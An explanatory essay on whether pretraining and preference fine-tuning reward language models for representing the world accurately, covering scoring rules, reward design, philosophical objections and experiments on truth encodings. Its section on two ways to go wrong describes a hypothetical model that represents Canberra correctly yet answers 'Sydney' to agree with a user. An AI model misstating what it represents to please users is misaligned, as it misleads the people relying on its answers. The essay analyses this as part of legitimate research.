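# Whether Training Rewards Language Models for Representing or Misrepresenting the World

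## How language models are trained and what an incentive means here

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train it in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict existing text. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions and carry out tasks in ways that people, or other models standing in for people, rate highly. Pretraining does not target truth, and post-training targets it only in part, but both may still affect it. A network that tracks the state of the world may predict text about the world more accurately, in which case pretraining favours something that resembles belief. If raters prefer answers that contradict what the network has tracked, post-training favours misstatement. Whether either effect occurs depends on what each stage scores and how the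 score changes the network.

### From text to probabilities

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, vectors of 6,144 numbers and 61 layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The numbers that pass through the layers, called activations, vary with the input, while the parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does, change only during training.

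*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) follows the prompt "New Orleans is in" through such a stack. The prediction depends only on the last layer's vector for the last token, "in", so any useful information from the earlier words must have reached that vector by then. The model compares this vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary to get one score per token, then rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

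### Predictive loss and honest probabilities

Pretraining compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The predictive loss is the average, over all positions in the text, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token:

L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and q is the probability the model gives that token based on all the tokens before it. The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A model that gives the actual next token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15 bits. The loss is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 6.6 bits at 0.01. It has no upper limit, so confident wrong predictions lead to very large losses.

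After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of text.

It is easy to say which probabilities come out best. Suppose that in some context the next token x follows a true distribution p, meaning the frequencies with which the various tokens really do come next. The expected loss of a model with probabilities q is then

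−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) is the entropy of the text and D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution. (Write out the two terms on the right and the p log p parts cancel.) *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states the same identity for whole strings of text. The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, and no change to the model can lower it. The divergence is the avoidable part. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains it as the additional bits one needs to encode the text with a code built for the wrong distribution. It is never negative, because the logarithm is a concave function and so −D = Σ p log₂(q/p) can be at most log₂ Σ q, which is at most zero. It equals zero only when q and p agree everywhere.

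If, for example, "The food was" is followed by "delicious" 70% of the time and "bland" 30%, a model that gives exactly those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.88 bits, which is the entropy of the distribution. An overconfident model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 averages 1.10 bits, and an underconfident model that gives 0.5 to each averages 1 bit. Any departure from the real frequencies, in either direction, increases the expected loss.

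A scoring rule is proper if the true probabilities get the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the score were simply the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, the honest forecast in the restaurant example would earn 0.58 on average, while claiming certainty of "delicious" would earn 0.70, so the rule would reward exaggeration. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, and it depends only on the probability given to the token that actually occurred. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that, apart from rescaling, it is the only strictly proper rule with this feature. This makes it practical for scoring whole texts. As *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially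 with their length, so a rule that needed the model's probability for every sequence would be impractical to compute.

"Honest" has a narrow sense here. The distribution p describes text, so the best possible predictor matches what people write, including their mistakes. If 70% of the documents that contained the words "the capital of Australia is" continued with "Sydney", the loss-minimising probability for "Sydney" in that context would be 0.7. As Aboulalaâ notes, high probability means that a continuation is typical, not that it is correct. The distribution also no longer describes only human writing, since about 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic. Real models don't reach the optimum either. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) lists limits of optimisation, of data and of what the network can express, and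 treats the true distribution as the best that training could achieve. The decomposition therefore gives the direction in which pretraining pushes a model, but how far a given model has moved in that direction has to be measured.

### Preference fine-tuning and its successors

A base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, continues text, which is not the same as answering people helpfully. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual remedy in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the base model on example answers that people wrote, then have it produce several answers to the same prompt and ask raters which of two they prefer.

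One such pair comes from PRISM, a dataset of judgements by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". A second named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking the latest sources. The second answer won. It was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label records only that it won. Comparing many such pairs may separate the effects of these features, depending on how often they occur together.

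Developers use the raters' choices to fit a reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. It is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The fitting assumes that the chance of a rater choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if one scores 2 points higher, its chance is about 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so no particular score means "true" or even "good".

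In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before this step. The optimal trade-off between score and drift has an exact mathematical formula. Some methods, such as the well-known direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of compared answers.

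Human raters now supply only some of the training signal. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons, which costs far less but introduces that model's biases. Where an answer can be checked, as in mathematics or programming, a program may score it. This removes the raters' opinions but, as Liu and colleagues caution, captures only a narrow notion of quality. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November 2026 talk, Lambert (2026) counts these verifiable rewards as one of the three standard post-training methods, along with training on demonstrations and preference fine-tuning, and says that developers rely heavily on language models as graders wherever automatic checking is impossible. Lambert also shows an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and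 OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The figures for later quarters are the firm's projections, but if they are even roughly right, post-training now uses much more compute than pretraining.

*K2-Horizon* describes how its developers trained separate versions of the largest model for search, knowledge work, tool use, reasoning and instruction following, and then merged them. Rules score the coding and logic answers, and another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, grades answers in mathematics and science. For factual questions that have an answer, a correct reply receives a reward of 1, a wrong one 0 and an admission of not knowing 0.25. For questions the developers marked as ones to decline, admitting ignorance receives 1 and any attempt to answer receives 0.

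During training, the model writes eight responses to each prompt. The training program takes each response's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the tokens of above-average responses more probable and those of below-average responses less probable. Suppose that on an answerable question two responses are right, four are wrong and two admit ignorance. The average is 0.31, which is above the 0.25 given for admitting ignorance, so the update makes such admissions slightly less probable, along with the wrong answers. If only one response is right and five are wrong, the average drops to 0.19 and the update makes admissions of ignorance more probable. In general, admitting ignorance becomes more probable when fewer than a quarter of the answers given are right.

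This threshold is sensible, but it is less precise than a proper scoring rule. A correct, unhedged answer earns the same reward whether it had a 30% or a 99% chance of being right, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to express different levels of confidence in the two cases. Researchers have to measure whether a model's confidence still matches its accuracy after fine-tuning.

### Incentives without desires

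In both stages, an incentive is a feature of the training objective that favours one kind of computation or output over another. If strengthening some computation inside the network lowers the loss or raises the reward, gradient updates tend to strengthen it, and over many updates the network comes to contain more of what scores well. In the example of the eight attempts, an average determined whether admissions of ignorance became more or less common, and this explanation does not assume that the model wants points.

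This distinction is easy to miss because scoring rules were first used with people. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the ordinary use, in which forecasters are paid by a strictly proper rule, so anyone who wants as much money as possible does best to report what they really believe. A language model cannot receive the payment, and it is unclear whether it would care about the money or has preferences at all. The usual argument that payment encourages sincerity therefore fails for language models. But q = p still minimises expected loss, whatever process produces q. The update rule, which acts on the network from outside, takes the place of the forecaster's wish for money.

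An incentive is also weaker evidence than people sometimes suppose of what a model does or does not compute. Aboulalaâ correctly observes that no term in the formula for the pretraining objective refers to the world. Some sceptics argue further that a system that only predicts sequences cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses the objective with the means of meeting it. Evolution maximises something like genetic fitness, yet humans, who are partly its products, track the truth in some domains because doing so helped. This analogy shows only that predicting text could favour tracking the truth, not whether it does, or about what. Training may also fail to produce what the incentive favours, because gradient descent moves in small steps from the network's current state and may never reach a computation that would have scored better.

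### What the objectives score, and two ways to go wrong

Both objectives score outputs. The predictive loss depends only on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next, so two networks with identical probabilities have identical losses, even if their activations differ. A reward model takes the prompt and the answer as input. The drift penalty compares output probabilities, and in the K2-Horizon update the reward acts only through the probabilities of tokens the model generated. Neither objective directly scores an internal representation, which is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and is available to later computation. Training still shapes representations, because the gradient runs back through every layer, but only through their effect on outputs.

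Researchers therefore need something other than the training score to find out what a model represents. A common tool is the probe, a small separate model trained to predict a property from another model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher feeds the language model many sentences already labeled true or false, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from those activations alone. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the activations carry information that correlates with truth, but this doesn't show whether the language model uses that information.

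A model can fail in two independent ways. Its representation of a fact may be inaccurate, and its statement may differ from its representation. For example, many people think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but it is Canberra. A model may make the same mistake in its representation, or it may represent the capital correctly and still say Sydney.

| | The statement follows the representation | The statement departs from the representation |
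|---|---|---|
| **The representation is accurate** | The activations mark Canberra as the capital, and the model answers "Canberra". | The activations mark Canberra as the capital. The user has said that it is surely Sydney, and the model answers "Sydney". |
| **The representation is inaccurate** | The activations mark Sydney as the capital, and the model answers "Sydney". | The activations mark Sydney as the capital. The user has said that it is surely Canberra, and the model answers "Canberra". |

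Each answer appears in two cells. A model may say "Sydney" because it has the fact wrong, or because it has the fact right but goes along with the user. The first problem calls for better information and the second for a different reward. In the bottom right cell, the answer is true, but the same habit of agreeing would have produced a falsehood with a different user. Scoring answers against the facts cannot distinguish between two cells with the same answer. Varying what the user says helps, because an answer that changes with the user's opinion does not rest on the model's representation alone, but it does not reveal which city the activations marked.

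## The argument that predicting text can reward tracking the truth

Calling a model's representation of the Australian capital accurate or inaccurate assumes that the model has such a representation. Some linguists and philosophers doubt that a system could acquire representations of this kind by learning to predict text. They accept that it may predict very well, but argue that nothing in it could be sensitive to truth, because it only deals with which words follow which. If they are right, pretraining cannot reward tracking the truth, because no network trained this way could track it.

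### The sequence-prediction objection

According to Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is a good answer after "Twinkle twinkle", and "the Shire" after a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned once the ring was destroyed. A reader sees a historical event, a nursery rhyme and a piece of fiction, but Shanahan argues that these differences do not appear at the level of what the model does.

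He also calls it a category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The difference is easier to see in a nursery rhyme, where someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state anything they could know.

Shanahan considers the reply that training might produce internal mechanisms sophisticated enough to warrant words like "belief". He answers that the mechanisms, "whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sequences the model predicts. He adds that the model has no access to an external reality to check its words against. The model may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but he considers "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" a figure of speech.

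Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, reach a similar conclusion from the training data. They write that the data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so the text a model generates cannot rest on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. They therefore call a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. More recently, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that developers train language models from start to finish to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs the models had would be about statistical correlations between tokens.

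### The octopus thought experiment

The best-known form of the argument from training data is the octopus story in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) by Bender and Koller (2020). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent. Intents concern things outside language, as a request to open the window concerns a window. A text corpus contains the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that no learner could work out the pairing from the corpus alone.

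In the story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies very accurately. He then cuts the cable and starts answering A himself. Small talk goes well, because its purpose is mainly social. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote when A talked about ropes and nails. A may well accept this. Later, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon, but O cannot help. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model,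 it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story supports two separate claims, that O does not know what the words refer to and that he will therefore give bad answers whenever the conversation turns to something new. The second claim has held up badly, since current chatbots give usable advice on improvised catapults. This does not refute Bender and Koller outright, because their argument covers only systems trained on nothing but string prediction, and chatbots have had further training. They also consider the possibility that models trained only on separate texts in two languages might come to translate as well as models trained on translations. They say this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they would infer from it that accurate translation does not require understanding. On that view, good performance would never show that a system had learned meaning.

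Bender and Koller also deny that more text would help, because people keep forming new intentions and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They are right that memorising cannot succeed. But suppose B had built the catapult and its arm had snapped. "Cool idea, great job!" would then be a poor prediction of B's message, and O would predict better if he had worked out what happens to a thin branch under a heavy load. So he has an incentive to track how catapults behave, even if the messages don't contain enough information for him to learn it.

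### A reply from ends and means

The objection moves from what a model has to achieve to what it can contain. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, challenge this move. Their reply comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The end for which a system is trained or selected does not settle the means by which it reaches that end.
2. Keeping track of what is true is often a useful means to ends other than truth.
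3. Predicting the next token may be one of these ends, because a capacity to tell true from false could improve the predictions.
4. It is therefore a live hypothesis that language models track the truth, and only empirical work can settle it.

They give the example of an investor who cares only about the return on her investments. She still has beliefs about how various firms will perform, and these help her choose between them. More generally, in decision theory, an agent combines probabilities, which express its beliefs, with utilities, which express what it cares about, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The agent cares only about utility, but it needs the probabilities to find the best option.

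The investor example shows that someone can pursue a single goal and still have beliefs. But she had beliefs before she started investing, so the example doesn't show that pursuing a goal could produce beliefs in a system that began with none. The comparison with evolution helps fill that gap. Levinstein and Herrmann cite philosophers who hold that selection favors organisms with accurate beliefs because such beliefs are useful. They also cite Quine's remark that creatures persistently wrong in their inductions tend to die before reproducing. Gradient descent likewise keeps what scores well without aiming at accuracy as such.

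The first premise is hard to deny. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Downes, Forber and Grzankowski point out that one could also describe a language model as a number cruncher. The model's objective and its pattern of rewards and punishments justify the description "next token predictor", and Downes et al. argue that similar reasoning should also support descriptions above the level of tokens. But the objective does not determine what a system's beliefs would be about. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* supposes that it does, but by that reasoning the investor would have beliefs only about returns.

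The objection also describes training too narrowly for most current products. When a program runs the code a model has written and rewards code that works, the training signal depends on more than which token came next. Bender and Koller similarly accept that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from the unit tests in public code, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give. Their condition is that the developer has equipped the learner to recognise and interpret those tests. The objection therefore applies most directly to base models.

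### What a fact is worth to a predictor

Premises 2 and 3 depend on what "useful" means. Decision theorists measure how useful a fact is by its value of information, which is how much better the best decision becomes, on average, if the decision-maker learns the fact before choosing. In text prediction, the decision is a set of probabilities, and a better decision has lower expected loss.

Let C be the text so far, X the next token and Z the answer to some factual question. The best expected loss a predictor can reach equals the entropy of the next token given what the predictor knows. Without Z this is H(X | C), and with Z it is H(X | C, Z). The value of Z is the difference:

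V(Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | C, Z) = E[ D( p(x | C, Z) ‖ p(x | C) ) ]

The right-hand side is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best prediction with the fact and the best prediction without it. It is zero when the two predictions always agree, so a fact has value only if knowing it sometimes changes the best prediction.

A collection of quiz answers might consist of geographical claims, each followed by "true" or "false". If half of the claims are true and the people answering are right 90% of the time, a predictor that knows no geography can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit per item. A predictor that knows the geography can give the correct answer a probability of 0.9, which lowers the average loss to 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits per item. Knowing the geography would not reduce the loss if the people had guessed at random.

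Now suppose they are wrong 90% of the time. Knowing the geography is again worth 0.53 bits, because the predictor can assign a probability of 0.9 to the incorrect answer. Pretraining may thus favour an accurate representation even where it also favours a false output. Knowing the truth helps with prediction because the text depends on it in some regular way, whether or not the text is true.

The formula assumes that a predictor can work out anything that follows from what it has read, however much computation that takes. If a text contains 17 × 24, the product has no value of information, because an ideal predictor could already calculate it. A real network has a limited number of layers for the calculation, and it may reach the right token by representing 408 in an intermediate layer. Value of information therefore measures what a fact adds to the information a predictor already has, but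 not how useful it is to represent something the predictor could in principle work out.

### When accurate beliefs do not pay

Levinstein and Herrmann concede that selection does not always favour accurate beliefs. They cite Stephen Stich for contexts in which there seems to be less pressure towards accuracy, and Rory Smead for strategic interactions in which misperceiving the payoffs brings an evolutionary advantage. In other contexts, selection does not favour having beliefs at all, or even works against it. Peter Godfrey-Smith, Elliott Sober, Christopher Stephens and Smead have each modelled when an organism should or should not learn from its environment and act on what it learns. Similarly, an investor who puts all her money into an index fund gets the market's return without a belief about any particular firm.

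Text prediction has counterparts to most of these cases. Where a context favours having beliefs but not having accurate ones, the closest counterpart is text that reflects what its writers think, regardless of the facts. A model predicting horoscopes benefits from knowing the rules astrologers use, but not from knowing whether the planets influence anyone's career. Training on such text rewards accuracy about the writers, which may or may not bring accuracy about their subject.

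Pretraining has no close counterpart to cases where misperception is beneficial because of how others respond. The text already exists when the model predicts it, so the probabilities the model assigns cannot change the next word. Preference fine-tuning is different because raters react to what the model has written.

Training doesn't reward a model for tracking the world when a fixed response predicts the text as well as an informed one. "Twinkle twinkle" is followed by "little star", and knowing astronomy doesn't help predict that. Knowing a fact also doesn't help if a surface feature of the text already provides the same information. For example, if false claims in some corpus always came with exclamation marks, a model could use the punctuation and ignore the facts. A less reliable cue still reduces how much the fact can improve predictions, and the cue may be much easier to compute.

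Training also gives less reward for learning a fact that rarely helps prediction. A fact that saves half a bit at one position in ten billion lowers the average loss by 0.00000000005 bits. A corpus as large as the one used to train the largest K2-Horizon model would contain about 1,500 such positions. Because a network has a finite number of parameters, storing that fact takes up capacity that could be used for patterns that recur in every paragraph.

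Pretraining may still reward tracking the truth, but it may do so for some facts and not others, depending on how regularly text reflects them, how often they matter for prediction and what simpler cues are available. How much tracking the truth improves prediction in practice has to be measured.

### Responding to the world through text

Shanahan's point about access to external reality still seems to hold, because a text-only model cannot check a fact against the world, even when the fact may be worth knowing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to state exactly what the model can do instead. It represents a decision problem as a graph whose arrows show what causes what, with one node for the decision and at least one for the utility it earns. Arrows into the decision show what the decision-maker observes. A policy is a rule that turns these observations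 into a decision, and it responds to a variable if changing that variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances. There is a *response incentive* on a variable when every optimal policy responds to it.

A response incentive differs from value of information, as their example of a university that predicts applicants' grades shows. In their hypothetical group of students, race influences which high school a student attends, and the high school influences the student's later grades. The predictor sees the high school but not the race. Race has no value of information, because once the predictor knows the school, race tells it nothing more about the grade. But there is a response incentive on race, because if a student's race had been different, the student might have attended a different school, which would change the best prediction. If the university hides the high school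 from the predictor, race has value of information, because seeing it would now help predict the grade. But there is no longer a response incentive on race, because the predictor receives no information about it and so no optimal policy can respond to it.

Everitt and colleagues do not discuss language models, but they note that their setting covers supervised learning, and text prediction has the same structure. The training corpus is the observation, the trained model's probabilities are the decision, and the negative predictive loss on new text is the utility. Geography corresponds to race in their example. It influences the content of atlases and encyclopedias, and through them what the model learns, as well as the new text on which the model is scored. If Burundi had been north of Rwanda, the atlases would have shown it there, and an optimal predictor would no longer favour "Burundi"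 after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". The best predictor's output therefore depends on the geography, even though direct access to the two countries would add almost nothing to the information already in the corpus.

If sensitivity to truth means this kind of dependence, Shanahan's claim that a predictor's mechanisms cannot have it is too strong. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows a response incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows still leads from that variable to the decision after one removes every observation that cannot help. But, as they acknowledge, this shows only that the causal structure makes an incentive possible, not how strong the incentive is. The result also describes optimal policies, which real training may not reach.

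The causal chain from facts to the model also passes through what people believe. If everyone who wrote about Burundi had been mistaken about where it lies, the model would have learned the mistake. A model can respond to the fact separately from the opinion only if the two affect the text differently, as when travellers' accounts conflict with the maps.

The argument is also limited because a system can respond to facts without having a representation that it uses to work anything out. An enormous table that listed the right probabilities for every possible context would respond to all the same facts as the network. An encyclopedia also responds to facts, since its entry on Burundi would have been different if the country had been somewhere else. The reason to expect such a representation in a language model is that no network can store every context. It has to produce predictions for new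 text from something more compact, which might be a representation of how things stand. Bender and Koller used the same reasoning to rule out memorising for the octopus. This reasoning makes an internal model of the world more plausible, though a large collection of shallow rules would also be more compact than the table.

### Reference and meaning

Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that their reply does not answer the whole objection. A sceptic could grant that a model tracks something like truth and still deny that its representations are truth-apt, or capable of being true or false. An internal pattern could be related in the right way to the patterns for "Rwanda" and "south" without being about a country in Africa.

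Bender and Koller make this point with a simpler test than the octopus. They imagine training a model on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Someone then shows the model a picture and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping. They admit that the test is ridiculously unfair, but say the unfairness is instructive because it shows what the training data lacked. The value of information does not answer this point, because it measures how much a variable improves predictions, and a variable with the right statistical behaviour improves them equally whether or not it refers to anything.

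One may object that people also refer to things they know only from words. Most people who have views about Burundi have never been there. Bender and Koller would answer that such people learned their language by sharing attention with others in a world they could all see. They cite evidence that Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and that infants in an English-speaking environment pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person but not from a recording. This is good evidence about how children learn but weaker evidence about what any possible learner needs, since a child in front of a television hears a tiny fraction of the language in a pretraining corpus.

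In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and that he never meant to deny beliefs to language models on metaphysical grounds. He argues that the word originally applies to creatures that change what they do and say after finding something out. A simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot, look inside and report whether it is full of water. The word needs fewer caveats for systems that also take in images, fetch web pages or run code, and fewer still for a robot with a camera. Bender and Koller likewise accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with perception or interaction, to the extent that this data reflects what speakers intend. So on either view, the answer may differ between a text-only base model and the products that developers build from it.

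For the text-only case, Levinstein and Herrmann propose studying the latent variables a model uses, which are unobserved quantities that help predict what is observed. For example, someone predicting coin tosses sees only heads and tails, but may do better by estimating the coin's bias. If researchers could identify the latent variables in a language model, they could ask whether these correspond to states of the world. Deciding whether such a variable can be true or false would still take philosophical work, because an estimate can improve predictions even if no one has settled what it estimates.

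## When telling true from false lowers predictive loss

An author's reliability may help to predict their text. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat, so a predictor that recognises the first claim as false can give the second a higher probability. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, use the term "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" for the idea that true statements tend to appear near true statements, and false ones near false ones.

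If the hypothesis is right, pretraining can reward a model for representing a general distinction between true and false. Recognising that a text gets its facts wrong could help the model predict the rest of that text, whatever the subject, whereas knowing where Burundi lies helps only with sentences about Burundi and its neighbours.

### Do false statements cluster?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the pattern in *MAVEN-Fact* (2024), a collection of articles in which annotators marked whether each event in the text happened and how certain this is. Dropping the uncertain cases left 71,274 event mentions in 2,913 articles. Annotators had labeled 2.09% of these mentions "certainly false". If such mentions were spread at random, both events in a pair would be certainly false 0.044% of the time. In pairs from the same article, both were certainly false 0.090% of the time, about twice as often.

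The annotators of *MAVEN-Fact*, however, judged each event from the text alone. "Certainly false" therefore means that the article presents the event as not having happened, as when it reports that a planned attack never took place. An accurate article about a cancelled concert tour could contain several events with this label, while an article that confidently described how NASA faked the moon landing might contain none. The result shows that events with this label cluster, which is at best indirect evidence about false claims.

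The association is also weak. At these rates, knowing the label of one event reduces uncertainty about the label of another in the same article by only about 0.0003 bits. Evidence from many sentences could add up, and real misinformation may cluster more strongly than denied events do, but this corpus cannot show the size of either effect.

### What one bit of truth is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language to study the benefit where clustering is strong. Each text consists of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject has exactly one correct attribute. A hidden variable T determines whether the text is true. With probability ρ, T equals 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T equals 0, and both attributes are random draws from a list of k possibilities.

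Suppose that a predictor has learned all the correct attributes and now has to predict the second one in a text. If it uses T, it can be certain of the answer in a true text, at a loss of zero. In a false text all k attributes are equally likely, which costs log₂ k bits. Its average loss is

L(with T) = (1 − ρ) log₂ k

A predictor that ignores T has to hedge in every text. It does best to give the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/k. When k is large, the correct attribute then costs about −log₂ ρ bits and a wrong one costs −log₂(1 − ρ) + log₂ k. Weighting these costs by how often they occur gives

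L(without T) ≈ −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ k

The last term is the same in both cases and cancels, so the saving is

L(without T) − L(with T) ≈ −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) = H₂(ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty about whether a text is true before reading any of it. If half the texts are true, using T saves 1 bit per text. If 80% are true, it saves 0.32 bits on each true text and 2.32 bits on each false one, an average of 0.72 bits. If 99% are true, the average saving falls to 0.08 bits, although using T still saves more than 6 bits on each false text. If all texts are true, using T saves nothing.

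T never appears in the text, but the predictor can usually infer it from the first attribute. If it has stored that the capital of France is Paris and then reads "Lima", the text must be false. An ideal predictor would make this inference anyway, so H₂(ρ) measures what a real network gains by making it. A stored fact can therefore help the predictor both to predict that fact's own attribute and to judge how far to trust the rest of the text.

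In this calculation, an attribute counts as "true" if it is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. By the same reasoning, if most texts named Sydney as the capital of Australia, training would reward a network for treating "Canberra" as a sign of an unreliable author.

### Facts first, truth later

A network can use this saving only if it has already learned the facts, which suggests that it learns to tell true texts from false ones later. Ravfogel and colleagues found this order when they trained a one-layer transformer on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of texts true. Within the first 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty in true and false texts alike. A probe began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At about the same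 time, the network began giving the correct attribute a lower probability in false texts. The separation took longer to appear when 99.9% of texts were true and never appeared when all of them were, as one would expect if the saving drives it.

A simplified version of the network shows how this can work. When the layer processes a subject, it adds the correct attribute to a running vector, and when it processes an attribute, it subtracts that attribute. In a true text the two contributions largely cancel, leaving a short vector. A normalisation step then rescales the vector to a standard length, which magnifies what remains, including the prediction for the second subject. In a false text the contributions do not cancel, so the vector is longer and rescaling shrinks the prediction. The network's prediction is therefore more confident after a true statement than after a false one.

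The researchers next trained small transformers with two to nine layers on sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of factual assertions such as where someone works. They made false versions by swapping in a wrong attribute of the same type, and they paired each sentence with another of the same truth value. The networks again memorised first and separated true from false afterwards, and by the end a probe on the last layer made almost no mistakes. But each network saw only one type of fact, so these runs don't show whether the distinction carries over from workplaces to, say, languages.

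All these networks learned from data that the researchers had built to satisfy the hypothesis. Ordinary pretraining data may not satisfy it, so they also tested Meta's existing model Llama-3-8B with sentences about which language a person speaks. When two false sentences came first instead of true ones, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of 4.55, which would add about 2.2 bits to the loss if the correct answer followed. The hypothesis predicts such a drop, but the drop could have other causes. For example, the model might continue a pattern in which names go with arbitrary languages, without representing any of the sentences as false.

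An intervention on the activations makes this alternative somewhat less likely. Ravfogel and colleagues averaged the activations for true sentences and for false ones, and added a multiple of the difference to one layer while the model was predicting. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer even after false sentences, so the model seems to use something in its activations that correlates with truth. (Whether such a truth direction counts as a belief is a further question.)

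They also followed the training of Pythia-6.9B, a model that the research group EleutherAI released at many stages of training. After 1,000 steps, it could complete almost none of the test facts, and false context made no difference to how uncertain it was. It could complete 82% of them after 80,000 steps and 87.5% at the end of training, after 143,000. Between those two points, the effect of false context on its uncertainty grew by about a quarter. The two phases overlapped much more than in the small networks, perhaps because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. Normalisation also did not appear to produce the separation. The artificial language therefore shows one way a truth distinction could arise, but it probably arose differently in Pythia.

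### Kinds of author

A reader can sometimes tell that a source is unreliable from its name or tone, without checking its claims. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model that predicts text can infer properties of the person likely to have written it, including beliefs and goals, and that these then affect what it generates. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to truth in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suppose that truthful sources such as the BBC and the *New York Times* share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model learns to represent these sources as a group, which they call a persona. A model that has inferred a truthful persona from the prompt would then generate what that kind of author would say, even on subjects where it has seen few such authors.

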